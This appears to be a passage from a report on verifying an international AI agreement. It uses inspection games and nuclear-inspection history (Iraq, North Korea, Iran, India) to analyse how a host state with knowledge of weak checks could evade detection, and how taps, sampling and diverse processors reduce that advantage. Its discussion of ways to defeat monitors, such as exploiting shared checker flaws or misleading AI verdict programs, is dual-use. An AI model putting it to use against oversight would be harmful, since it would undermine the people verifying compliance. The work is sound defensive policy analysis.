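The inspector can play without guessing the host's strategy. It can keep one running score of how badly it would have done so far if route 1 had the broken layer and another for route 2, then choose its next move so that neither score gets too high. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) extends a related method to games in which the state changes over time and the informed player controls the changes. This is closer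 to the host's position, since its engineers can rewire the building between rounds.

The host keeps its advantage, however, when the inspector can see its moves but can't do anything about the weakness. In the two-route game, the inspector can act on what it learns because the team fully makes up for the broken layer. Suppose instead that the team made no difference, so that the chance of detection was always zero on the broken route and 80% on the sound one. A host that didn't know which route was broken would face a 40% chance of detection on average, while a host that knew could take the broken route every time and never be detected, whatever the inspector learned.

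The broken layer also has to stay the same from round to round. If a new coin toss each round decided which layer was broken, and only the host saw the result, the host's past choices would reveal nothing about the next round. The host would face a 40% chance of detection every time.

### Violations that nobody sees

A more basic difficulty in applying the theorem to a treaty is that Aumann and Maschler's model and Li and colleagues' model both require each side to see the other's past moves. An inspector does not see a violation it has missed, so it cannot learn from the route the host took.

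In that case the host can use its knowledge repeatedly. Suppose it cheats twice, at moments the inspector cannot predict, and a new coin toss decides the team's location each time. Each violation on the broken route has a 60% chance of going undetected, so both go undetected with probability 0.6², or 36%. An ignorant host that used the same route both times would have a 20% chance of escaping detection twice (0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.2²).

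The inspector usually learns only a little from a month without alarms, and it learns less the less often the host cheats. Suppose the team has watched route 1 for a month and no alarm has sounded on either route. If the inspector were certain that an informed host had cheated that month, its confidence that route 2 has the broken layer should rise from 50% to 83%, since the team would probably have caught the host on route 1. If it thought there was only a 1% chance that the host had cheated, its confidence should rise to just 50.2%.

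Von Stengel's inspector learns nothing it needs from missed violations, because it already knows how well a visit works and only has to decide when to visit. In the two-route game, the inspector would have learned from a missed violation where its equipment was failing.

A host that needs to cheat only once would have little to fear even from an inspector that saw everything afterwards, because the secret training run would be over by the time the host's choice of route revealed the broken layer. The host's chance of detection is 40% whether it cheats in the first month of the agreement or the hundredth. The long-run average matters only to a host that has to cheat repeatedly. In a treaty, the first detection might also end the game, whereas Aumann and Maschler's players keep playing regardless.

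Later discoveries can partly restore the conditions of the theorem. If a whistleblower reveals an old violation, or new software finds one in the records that Cankaya wants inspectors to keep, the inspector learns which route the host chose. That makes it riskier for the host to use the same weakness again.

### When the inspectors' whereabouts leak

The host may also find out where the inspectors are, which is separate from knowing which layer is broken. Each piece of knowledge makes the other more useful. The table assumes that the inspector places the team by coin toss and that the deterrence threshold is 30%.

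| What the host knows | Detection probability if it cheats | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 60% | Complies |
| Only where the team is | 40% | Complies |
| Only which layer is broken | 40% | Complies |
| Both facts | 0% half the time, 80% the rest | Cheats half the time and is never caught |

Knowing either fact alone lowers the detection probability to 40%, which is still enough to deter cheating. A host that knows both can wait until the team is on the sound route and then cheat without risk.

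*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that the damage from a leak depends on how the defender randomises. In its example, a defender has two teams to protect four targets. When the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if a team is there and loses 2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 or loses 1. Without a leak, the best plan protects each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the other two one-third of the time. The defender's expected payoff is then 0 whichever target the attacker chooses.

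Now suppose the attacker can see whether a team is guarding target 1.

| How the defender places its two teams | Defender's expected result after the leak |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | −4/3 |
| The same coverage of each target, spread over all six possible pairs | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, plus target 2 (5/9 of the time), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 |

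The first two plans protect every target equally often, but the first does much worse because an attacker who looks at target 1 learns where both teams are. The third plan, which is the best possible, always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking at it. An inspector that published only how often it covers each site would therefore leave out how much can be learned about the other sites by observing one, which is important.

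Xu and colleagues also prove that the best plan is hard to compute in general, even in this simple type of game, but computing it becomes manageable if only a few targets can leak. An inspectorate could limit leaks to a few targets by working out which of its movements the host can observe and keeping the others hidden.

How much an attacker gains from knowing where the defences are depends on how many routes it has around them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares intruders in a computer network who know where the defender has put its sensors, have only a rough idea, or know nothing. In the network of a warehouse robot, most routes to the critical parts run through a few points, and the best defence is the same against all three kinds of intruder. In a larger network with four largely separate lines of attack,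 the best defence depends on what the intruder knows.

They also work through a network with two short routes and one long one. An intruder gets through an unguarded short route 80% of the time and the long one 35% of the time, and the defender can guard one point. An intruder that sees which point is guarded takes an unguarded short route and succeeds 80% of the time. An intruder that thinks each of the four possible points is equally likely to be guarded still takes a short route, but succeeds only 60% of the time if the defender does choose among the points with equal probability.

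Kouam and Rass make the defender choose a fixed placement because they consider random ones hard to carry out in practice. If the defender instead chose which of the two short routes to guard by tossing a coin, an intruder who knew the odds would succeed 40% of the time on either short route and 35% of the time on the long one. Its best chance would be half that of an intruder who could see the guarded point. The sensors in their model never miss, however, so the model covers knowledge of where the checks are but not of which ones fail.

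### What to announce and what to conceal

The inspector can therefore publish the odds of an inspection. Doing so can deter the host and, if the odds are well chosen, gives it nothing to exploit. The location of the next inspection should stay secret, because a host that knows it in advance can cheat elsewhere or wait.

Deciding how to respond to a weakness is harder when the inspector has found it and the host may not have. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) analyses a defender that knows how vulnerable its sites are and must protect them before an attacker chooses where to strike. Spending more on a vulnerable site makes an attack there less damaging, but it may also reveal to the attacker that the site is weak. An inspector would face the same problem if it discovered a flaw by comparing results from many countries and then installed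 extra meters only in the affected buildings.

Powell finds that keeping vulnerabilities secret usually matters more than protecting the vulnerable sites if extra spending does no more good there than at other sites. The defender then allocates its resources in the same way however vulnerable the sites are. If extra spending does more good at the vulnerable sites, protecting them may be worth revealing which sites they are.

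The two-route game shows roughly when the inspector should send the team to the broken route. Suppose the inspector knows which layer is broken, the host does not, and the host can see where the team goes. If the team raises detection on the broken route from zero to 80%, the inspector should send it there, because the host gains nothing from learning why it went. But if the team can raise detection only to 30%, its arrival would reveal to the host a route with a 30% chance of detection. If the inspector instead placed the team by coin toss, the host could not tell which route was broken, and its best choice, the route without the team, would carry a 40% chance of detection.

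A defender may even want to leave some places openly weak. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) finds that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, or to refuse free extra protection there. The weak spot can draw attacks away from places where they would do more harm. An inspector might similarly tolerate a known weakness on a route too small for a dangerous training run, but that would be a mistake if the host could combine several such routes.

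Whether the inspector should publish the quality of each layer depends on the deterrence threshold. Suppose the layers detect 80% of violations in half the buildings and 40% in the other half, and the host cannot tell which buildings are which. If the inspector publishes nothing, the host expects a 60% chance of detection in every building.

| Deterrence threshold | Inspector publishes nothing | Inspector names the strong buildings |
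|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ignorant host complies everywhere | Ignorant host cheats in the weak buildings |
| 70% | Ignorant host cheats anywhere | Ignorant host complies in the strong buildings |

If the inspector names only the strong buildings, the host can infer that the rest are weak. With the 70% threshold, the inspector could do better still by certifying all the strong buildings and just under a third of the weak ones, chosen at random. Violations in certified buildings would then face slightly more than a 70% chance of detection on average, enough to deter an ignorant host in nearly two-thirds of all buildings. This splits the host's belief in the same way that Aumann and Maschler's informed player splits its opponent's.

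None of this works against an informed host, which already knows which buildings are weak and will cheat there at either threshold, whatever the inspector publishes. Secrecy about weak layers is therefore most useful early in an agreement, before the host has learned from its own mistakes and replica tests. Choosing the team's location by a secret coin toss stays useful for longer. In the two-route game, it gives at least a 40% chance of detection even against a host that knows which layer is broken, as long as the host cannot see the result of the toss.

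Hidden strengths can catch a host but cannot deter it. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the inspector has secretly repaired the broken layer. An informed host that still expects a 40% chance of detection will cheat, although the actual chance is now 80%. If the inspector had announced the repair, the host would have complied. Announcing is therefore better for preventing violations, unless it would help the host get around the improvement. As a compromise, MIRI suggests publishing a minimum sensitivity and concealing the true figure. This deters a host only if the published minimum is high enough, or if the host believes that the true figure is well above it.

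## What past nuclear inspections show about hosts' knowledge

In the models, an informed host knows exactly which layer is broken. A real host might know where the checks are weak but misjudge how weak they are, or what an inspector would notice. Nuclear inspections since the 1980s provide evidence on both points. Much of it comes from former inspectors, who can report what a state did more reliably than what its officials were thinking.

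### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA regularly inspected its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors could enter only four locations there: two reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel-making laboratory. A former inspector in PNNL's series of conversations, *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, remembers a huge site with hundreds of buildings. Thorne (1992) estimated in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the inspected areas covered little more than a quarter of the site.

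Iraq started every part of its nuclear weapons programme at Tuwaitha, mostly in buildings the inspectors never entered. From 1982 it worked there on *electromagnetic isotope separation*, which uses powerful magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind. Davis and Kay, who served as inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers by 1991.

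Iraq also knew that the inspectors would come twice a year, in April and November, so it could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits. It secretly used a reactor that the IAEA inspected to make about three grams of plutonium, by putting uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display. A bomb needs several kilograms, but this showed that Iraq could cheat at an inspected reactor without being caught.

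The risk of detection also influenced Iraq's choice of enrichment method. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. Electromagnetic separation, which Iraq chose instead, needed only parts that any research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered the large iron pieces for its magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. Cheap electricity was another reason for the choice, since the method uses a great deal of it. Iraq also pursued a much more conspicuous method, enrichment with fast-spinning centrifuges, and Western intelligence agencies followed its purchases for years, according to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

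The gaps in the IAEA's inspections of Iraq were publicly known. In the early 1980s, *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* criticised the agency's limited authority and its advance notice of visits, and noted that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had gone to Iraq since 1976. The IAEA knew that it could not enter most areas of Tuwaitha, though only Iraq knew what those areas contained.

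The inspectors' main error was to misjudge how Iraq would behave, rather than how well their checks worked. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, writes that the international community had assumed that states would keep their treaty promises. According to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*, inspectors were not allowed to consider media reports, although newspapers had written about Iraqi nuclear smuggling. The United States knew about an undeclared uranium plant at Al Qaim, but the IAEA did not, and its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Iraq's nuclear programme stayed hidden from inspectors for about a decade, until Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

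### How photographs exposed Tarmiya

In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and talk to anyone. When the first team arrived in May, Iraq still knew far more than the inspectors did and was using that knowledge to mislead them. Workers had removed equipment from buildings and scattered rubble to cover traces of it. At Tarmiya, a large site north of Baghdad, Iraqi officials told inspectors that the factory made electrical transformers.

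The inspectors found no enrichment machines, but they noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's official account. They took photographs back to Vienna. PNNL reports that a veteran of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, sorted them into two piles. He said one pile showed a large building for enriching uranium to about 5%, and the other showed a smaller building for enriching it further. He recognised the layout because his laboratory had used it in the 1940s. Iraq later confirmed that he was right.

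Iraq had apparently expected the empty halls to reveal little, and it had some reason to. Western experts considered electromagnetic separation obsolete, which had helped keep the programme secret. Even after the evidence began to appear, some found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on the method. But Iraq could not remove the power supply or disguise the shape of the buildings, and the IAEA could call on people who had used the method themselves.

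A defector also described a huge electromagnetic project, and reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the first inspectors had left. The second team looked for these discs, which turned out to be parts of the magnets. Its early attempts failed because Iraq had at least six hours' notice each time. On 23 June, Iraqi officials kept the team out of a military site where the inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving. The site was empty when the officials let the team in three days later.

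On 28 June the team arrived at another military compound without warning. Guards refused to let it in, but inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving from the back. Their colleagues drove round the compound and photographed the trucks and their cargo, despite Iraqi gunfire. In a new declaration on 7 July, Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

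By then Iraq had installed 8 of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building and made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of only 4%. Davis and Kay estimate that the finished plant could have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

Iraq's efforts to hide the Tarmiya plant had already drawn attention to it during the war. An American aircraft diverted from another mission happened to hit the plant's largest building with a few rockets. Davis and Kay report that reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which confirmed the building's importance, and large air raids followed.

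Iraq also overestimated what others knew. Kelley, who was also an inspector there, says Iraq accidentally disclosed a centrifuge factory at Al Furat that Western intelligence agencies had not known about. Such mistakes undermined Saddam Hussein's policy, which, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, was to admit publicly only to the parts of his weapons programmes that foreign governments already knew about.

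### What samples revealed in North Korea and Iran

In Iraq the IAEA learned to use *swipe sampling*, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory examines the tiny particles the cloth picks up. North Korea had little chance to find out how much the method could reveal before inspectors used it there in 1992.

North Korea controlled its nuclear site at Yongbyon and knew what it had done there. It had declared separating only a small amount of plutonium, in a building it called a chemical laboratory but that was bigger than a standard plutonium separation plant. Its officials let inspectors take swipe samples, although they were not obliged to at the time. A former inspector in the PNNL conversations recalls that the North Koreans did not know what the samples could reveal and learned it later "with great anguish".

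The mixture of plutonium isotopes in used fuel depends partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. North Korea's did not, and Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, compared them to two gloves that did not make a pair. North Korea had also covered a suspected waste site with earth and trees, but satellites had photographed it before and after. The IAEA's experts recognised the earlier layout because it resembled a waste site in Iraq.

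In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The samples had shown that its declaration was wrong, but without further access the inspectors could not determine how much plutonium it had made. Like the secretly repaired layer in the two-route game, the samples helped catch the host but could not deter it.

The evidence that North Korea misjudged what the samples would reveal is good but indirect. It comes from inspectors' recollections and from North Korea's agreement to sampling it could have refused. Its officials might have understood some of the risk and thought a refusal would look worse, but even then they underestimated what the laboratories would find.

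By 2003 it was widely known what swipe samples could reveal, and Iran was more careful. It also had years of practice with inspectors. It had invited the IAEA to visit sites since 1991, but the two sides agreed in advance on the places, timing and equipment. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), the IAEA did not even bring satellite-navigation equipment, which would have shown whether the Iranians were taking inspectors to the right place. Iran then presented the lack of findings as proof of its innocence.

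In early 2003 the IAEA wanted to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran admitted that it had made centrifuge parts there but denied testing them with uranium. It refused to allow sampling until August, and by then it had substantially renovated the building. The IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the site.

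Iran clearly understood that the samples might incriminate it, since it had little reason to delay them otherwise. But it wrongly thought the renovation would remove the evidence, and it may not even have known everything in its own building. Iran said the most highly enriched particles had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that the evidence largely supported this. A host that controls a site may still not know what a laboratory could find there.

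Samples can also mislead inspectors. Kelley recalls that the IAEA contaminated several samples from Iraq and then wrongly accused Iraq based on the results. In such a case, the host knows the accusation is false but may be unable to prove it.

AI inspectors could not rely on the same kind of surprise, because uranium particles can stay in a building for years, whereas a secret training run leaves much less behind. The closest equivalent is Cankaya's re-examination of old network records, which would work only if the taps had recorded the right data.

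### What inspectors give away

A host can learn how it is being monitored from the evidence the other side shows it. India's nuclear tests in 1998 are the best-known example, although no inspectors were involved. In 1995, American satellites photographed preparations at India's test site, and the American ambassador reportedly showed Indian officials the evidence while urging them not to test. Journalists and intelligence historians have written that India learned from this what the satellites could see. Before the 1998 tests, its engineers reportedly worked at night and hid their equipment and cables. The first explosions, on 11 May, took the United States by surprise.

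India therefore appears to have judged the weakness correctly. But the evidence that the 1995 meeting was decisive comes mainly from later interviews and press reports, and India could have learned about satellites in other ways. The deception was also easier because American analysts did not expect the new Indian government to do what it had promised in its campaign. The tests broke no treaty that India had joined, so the case shows only that a state can learn to evade a rival's intelligence agencies.

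Iraq used information from its inspectors in a different way. The United States gave the inspectors drawings of Iraqi sites with its own building numbers, and some inspectors broke the rules by showing these to the Iraqis. According to Kelley, Iraq then used the American numbers when it answered questions. When inspectors later obtained Iraqi documents with the original numbers, Iraq refused to explain how the two systems matched. The inspectors worked hard to match them, often without success.

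Iraq may also have had someone inside the inspection effort. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run much of the weapons programme, defected to Jordan. When UN officials came to interview him, he told them to remove their Arabic interpreter because the man worked for him. Kelley counts this among several cases in which insiders gave away sensitive information, and he blames the UN's lack of security vetting.

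The evidence that Iraq had such sources before the war is much weaker. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed that Iraqi officials had learned about the weaknesses of safeguards from inside the IAEA. However, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, Hussain Shahristani, told The Independent that Hamza was a minor figure who exaggerated his own importance. The leaks of the 1990s do not support Hamza's claims about the 1980s. Iraqi officials could have seen without a spy that inspectors came twice a year and entered the same four locations.

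A similar allegation about Iran also needs better evidence. OODA Loop's *Iran used secret U.N. records to evade nuclear probes* reports that Iranian officials circulated internal IAEA documents between 2004 and 2006, citing Middle Eastern intelligence officials. If so, Iran could have prepared its answers before inspectors asked their questions. But the intelligence officials are unnamed, and the report says only that Iran was likely able to use the documents this way.

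### Concealment without hidden weapons

By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq and destroyed the equipment it knew Iraq had used in its weapons programme. In the following years Iraq still obstructed inspectors, especially those from UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Many foreign officials concluded that Iraq still had something to hide. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, their investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

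Saddam may have obstructed the inspections to protect himself. UNSCOM wanted to inspect the security organisations that it suspected of hiding weapons, but those organisations also protected him from coups and assassination. He had some grounds for suspicion, because UNSCOM let certain inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their official task. Information about where his guards were and how they communicated could have helped his enemies even if Iraq had no weapons left.

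At least for the period before the invasion, Kelley rejects another common explanation, that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might still have weapons. Kelley's reason is that Iraq openly insisted its nuclear programme was over and worked hard to prove it. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheaters Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders found it harder than outsiders realised to get their subordinates to cooperate with inspectors. Some of what looked like a policy of deception may have been officials acting on their own.

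Iraq had also made its innocence hard to prove. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed equipment and documents, which Baute calls its most damaging act of concealment. Iraq knew what it had destroyed, but the inspectors had to dig in the desert for remains. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (Milan, 2020) quotes Jafar, the head of the nuclear programme, who later said that one cover-up had led to another and that the policy always backfired.

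The obstruction breached Iraq's duty to cooperate, but it was poor evidence of hidden weapons. How much an inspector should infer from obstruction depends on how often honest hosts obstruct. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a host is cheating, and that cheating hosts obstruct inspections 90% of the time. If honest hosts obstruct only 5% of the time, obstruction raises the chance of cheating to 89%. If honest hosts have other secrets and obstruct 60% of the time, obstruction raises it only to 39%.

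Such secrets may be unrelated to security. In Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, officials withheld financial records largely to hide corruption, according to Kelley. An honest operator of an AI data centre might want to keep inspectors away from trade secrets, customers' data or military work that the agreement allows.

### Successes that never became known

The known cases suggest that hosts often find the gaps in inspections but misjudge what inspectors can learn by other means. These cases cannot show how often this happens, because a state that judged everything correctly might never have appeared in the record.

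Suppose twenty states try to exploit a weakness. Ten judge the inspectors' abilities correctly and succeed, while the other ten misjudge them and fail. If 10% of the successful deceptions and 90% of the failed ones become known, the known cases will be one success and nine failures. Someone who studied only those ten cases would conclude that hosts misjudge inspectors 90% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

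Some secrets became known only through a war or because the people who kept them chose to reveal them.

| What the state kept secret | How it became known |
|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Iraq lost a war and had to accept exceptionally intrusive inspections |
| Iraq's buried centrifuge designs and parts | The scientist who had buried them handed them over in 2003 |
| India's preparations for its 1998 tests | India announced the tests after carrying them out |
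| South Africa's seven nuclear devices | The government announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled them |
| Libya's drawings of a nuclear weapon | Libya told inspectors about them in 2003 |

The Indian and South African cases show how long a state can keep a secret from foreign intelligence agencies, though neither state was hiding these activities from treaty inspectors. The most troubling case for inspectors is that of Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme. After the 1991 war, he put the designs and several key components in a barrel and buried it in his garden. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*, he repeatedly lied to inspectors and once hid behind a wall for hours to avoid them. Inspectors had worked out the centrifuge programme by 1995 but never found the barrel, although they had the right to search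 anywhere in the country. Obeidi gave up its contents after the 2003 invasion in exchange for refuge in the United States.

A formal conclusion that a state has declared all its nuclear material can be wrong. By 2012 the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, but Kelley reports that several kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul in 2014. Inspectors had missed them despite spending years examining Iraq's nuclear programme. The compounds posed little danger and may have been forgotten rather than hidden.

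The record also leaves out states that noticed a weakness and did not exploit it, so nobody can calculate how often knowledge of a gap leads to cheating. Nor can anyone calculate how often cheating succeeds without knowing the successes. The nuclear cases show that both kinds of error are possible, but they provide no rate that an AI inspectorate could use in its detection estimates.

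## Rules on equipment, sampling and testing that reduce the advantage

An inspectorate can try to reduce the host's advantage by keeping the host from learning of a weakness, making that knowledge less useful, or learning about the weakness too. Each approach takes money or time, or means giving up secrets, and a rule that helps the inspectorate discover a weakness may also reveal it to the host.

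### The host's right to examine the equipment

Few states would accept the simplest way to keep the host ignorant, which is to install sealed devices and forbid anyone to look inside. A device that can detect whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also handle the model itself, customers' messages and trade secrets. Hosts have some reason to be suspicious, since UN inspectors in Iraq planted sensing devices unrelated to their official task.

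Nuclear arms controllers have the same problem with warheads, because a detector good enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its design. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, distinguish *certification*, in which the host makes sure that a device will not give away secrets, from *authentication*, in which the inspector makes sure that its readings are true. Either is fairly easy alone, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

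The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, looked for a way to let the IAEA check material from American and Russian nuclear weapons. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA office responsible for the work, describes it in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. The parties considered every possible measurement and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose an *information barrier*, which compares the measurement with an agreed value and shows the inspector only whether the result is higher or lower.

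Each country would have to manufacture the instruments used on its own territory, and its security officials would certify them. The IAEA could not use its normal authentication methods under these conditions, and Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task. He later described it as one of the unresolved issues, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

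American and Russian inspectors had an easier task under the New START treaty of 2010, because their neutron detectors only had to show that an object was not nuclear. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed the inspecting state to bring its own detectors if the two sides could not agree to use the host's. The inspecting state first had to give the host one item of each model "for purchase or examination", and the host had up to 30 days to accept or refuse it. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* set the same rule under the earlier START treaty. Russia examined new American detectors for 30 days before approving them, according to Sandia Lab News.

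A host that bought a detector under this rule owned an exact replica of the one used in inspections and could practise on it in secret for as long as it liked. That may matter little for a simple neutron counter, but a network tap is more complicated and has more places where a flaw could go unnoticed.

Cankaya's design could reduce how much of the inspector's equipment the host needs to see. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspector's tap sends out. The host calculates the same hashes from its own data and confirms that nothing else is leaving. It also passes the signal through its own converter, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. The inspector receives another copy to check that the host has not changed the contents. Only simple optical parts with no processor must be open to inspection by both sides. A host that controls every outgoing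 path has less reason to take the inspector's processor apart.

Both sides still face some risk. The host can watch how the processor behaves in its building, and the inspector's device can leak one bit of information (a yes or a no) each time it fails on purpose. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many failures they will tolerate before investigating. He expects hosts to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the computers it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

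### Hiding which copy or record the inspector will check

If the host must examine the equipment, the inspector can at least hide which copy it will use. MacArthur and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals.
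4. The inspector's laboratory examines the copy it took home, while both sides test the other one on site.
5. The inspector uses the tested device.

The inspector can take apart a device that the host had every opportunity to alter, and the host never has to hand over a device that has measured a secret object.

Suppose the host certifies ten copies, some of which it has secretly altered. The inspector uses one and examines another in its laboratory, which can detect any alteration.

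| Copies the host altered | Chance that the laboratory finds an alteration | Chance that an altered copy goes into use and the laboratory finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

A host that alters one of the ten copies is as likely to be caught as to succeed, and three times as likely if the laboratory examines three copies. But if the laboratory could not recognise the alteration, the host could alter all ten and succeed every time. A check that only compares the device with its documentation would also miss a mistake in the joint design, since every copy would match the documentation.

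The procedure also requires the inspector to guard the chosen device inside the host's building, which MacArthur and colleagues consider extremely difficult. They warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes. They assume that both sides are committed to the treaty, so they don't address a host that isn't, which is the most important case here.

Versions of this procedure have been used before. Under New START, up to three sets of detectors were kept in tamper-proof containers at each point of entry, and the inspectors chose which to use when they arrived. The whole American programme needed fewer than 24 sets. An AI agreement might need thousands of network taps, but mass production would make spare copies cheap.

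*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a detector, designed jointly by the two countries, that shows a green light if a container holds the declared material and a red light if it doesn't. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module and can then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the inspector could still examine every module except the one that processed the data. However, in a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon, the host supplied all the equipment used in the dismantlement area, and the inspectors did not authenticate it.

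Random selection works for records too. Cankaya's taps send out hashes continuously, and weeks or years later the inspector can choose some at random to check. The host fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a chosen hash. It therefore has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which records the inspector will open, and it cannot rewrite them afterwards. Aumann and Lindell's protocol relies on the same order of events.

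An inspector can check a very large system with a small sample. Cankaya describes 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. The host could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method that does not reveal the underlying data, to prove that it had handled a request as claimed. At the speed researchers have achieved for a fairly small language model, 100 extra chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, one for every 1.6 million requests. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, he estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the total.

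Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly five million. The method is therefore much better at catching a large violation, such as a long training run that leaves many records, than at catching a few forbidden questions to a permitted model.

Sampling hides which items the inspector will check, but it does not fix flaws in the check itself, as in the earlier example of forbidden parts. Suppose 1% of the records show a violation. In one case, each check has an independent 10% chance of missing a violation. In the other, there is a 10% chance that the checking program has a flaw that makes it miss every violation.

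| Records checked | Detection probability with separate errors | Detection probability with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93% | 86% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Adding checks quickly compensates for independent errors, but if there is a 10% chance that all the checks share a flaw, no number of them can raise the probability of detection above 90%. If the host knows the flaw is there, that probability is zero. Sampling also cannot find a violation in data that bypassed the tap, because the inspector has no hash of that data to select.

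MIRI suggests that inspectors take some of the host's hardware away to X-ray it or dismantle it completely. A host can practise against a replica of a network tap, but not against a laboratory it has never seen, so it would have to guess what the inspectors might miss. Quick visual checks could cover most of a data centre, but opening a server means taking it out of service, and fully dismantling it destroys it. MIRI is unsure whether even laboratory examination would deter a state that has hidden something deep inside its hardware. An honest host may also object to losing hardware that contains trade secrets.

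### Making a known weakness less useful

When the host produces the records the inspector has chosen, computers in an isolated area of the host's data centre have to check them. If the inspector relied on one type of processor, a host that found a flaw in it could pass every check. Cankaya therefore wants at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The sets would come from different suppliers and run different software. Each set would repeat the AI calculation on the same data, and no result would leave the isolated area unless all their verdicts matched.

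A host that can fool the inspector's computers must then fool the third party's as well. If it has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in the inspector's set and an independent 10% chance of knowing one in the third party's, it has a 1% chance of being able to defeat both. If there were also a 5% chance that the host knew a usable flaw in a component both sets share, that figure would rise to about 6%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how different the suppliers are. Two companies may buy parts from the same factory or use the same open-source code.

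The most powerful chips are too complicated for either side to trust fully, even if they come from a friendly supplier. Cankaya proposes having such a chip repeat the calculation without access to the result the host claimed. A much simpler device, which the inspector trusts, then compares the two results. A compromised chip cannot fake a match without access to the claimed result, so a host gains much less from knowing that chip's flaws.

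Separate suppliers do not help if all three sets of computers rely on the same flawed test. They might correctly repeat a calculation and then use the same AI program to judge whether its purpose was legal. If the host knows how to mislead that program, all three sets will give the same wrong verdict. Cankaya lists making such programs resistant to manipulation as an open research problem.

Disagreements are another problem, since different processors can round numbers differently. Cankaya proposes that the host record details such as how many requests it processed together, which would let the other computers reproduce the arithmetic exactly. With 11,000 checks a day, an innocent disagreement in one check out of a million would cause about four investigations a year. A rate of one in 10,000 would cause about one a day, and the inspectors might start to treat disagreements as routine, in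 which case a host could hide a real violation among them.

The design is still a working draft. Cankaya says the arrangement of mutually distrustful processors needs engineering tests and deliberate attacks, and he leaves open how to install the equipment securely.

### Learning what the host already knows

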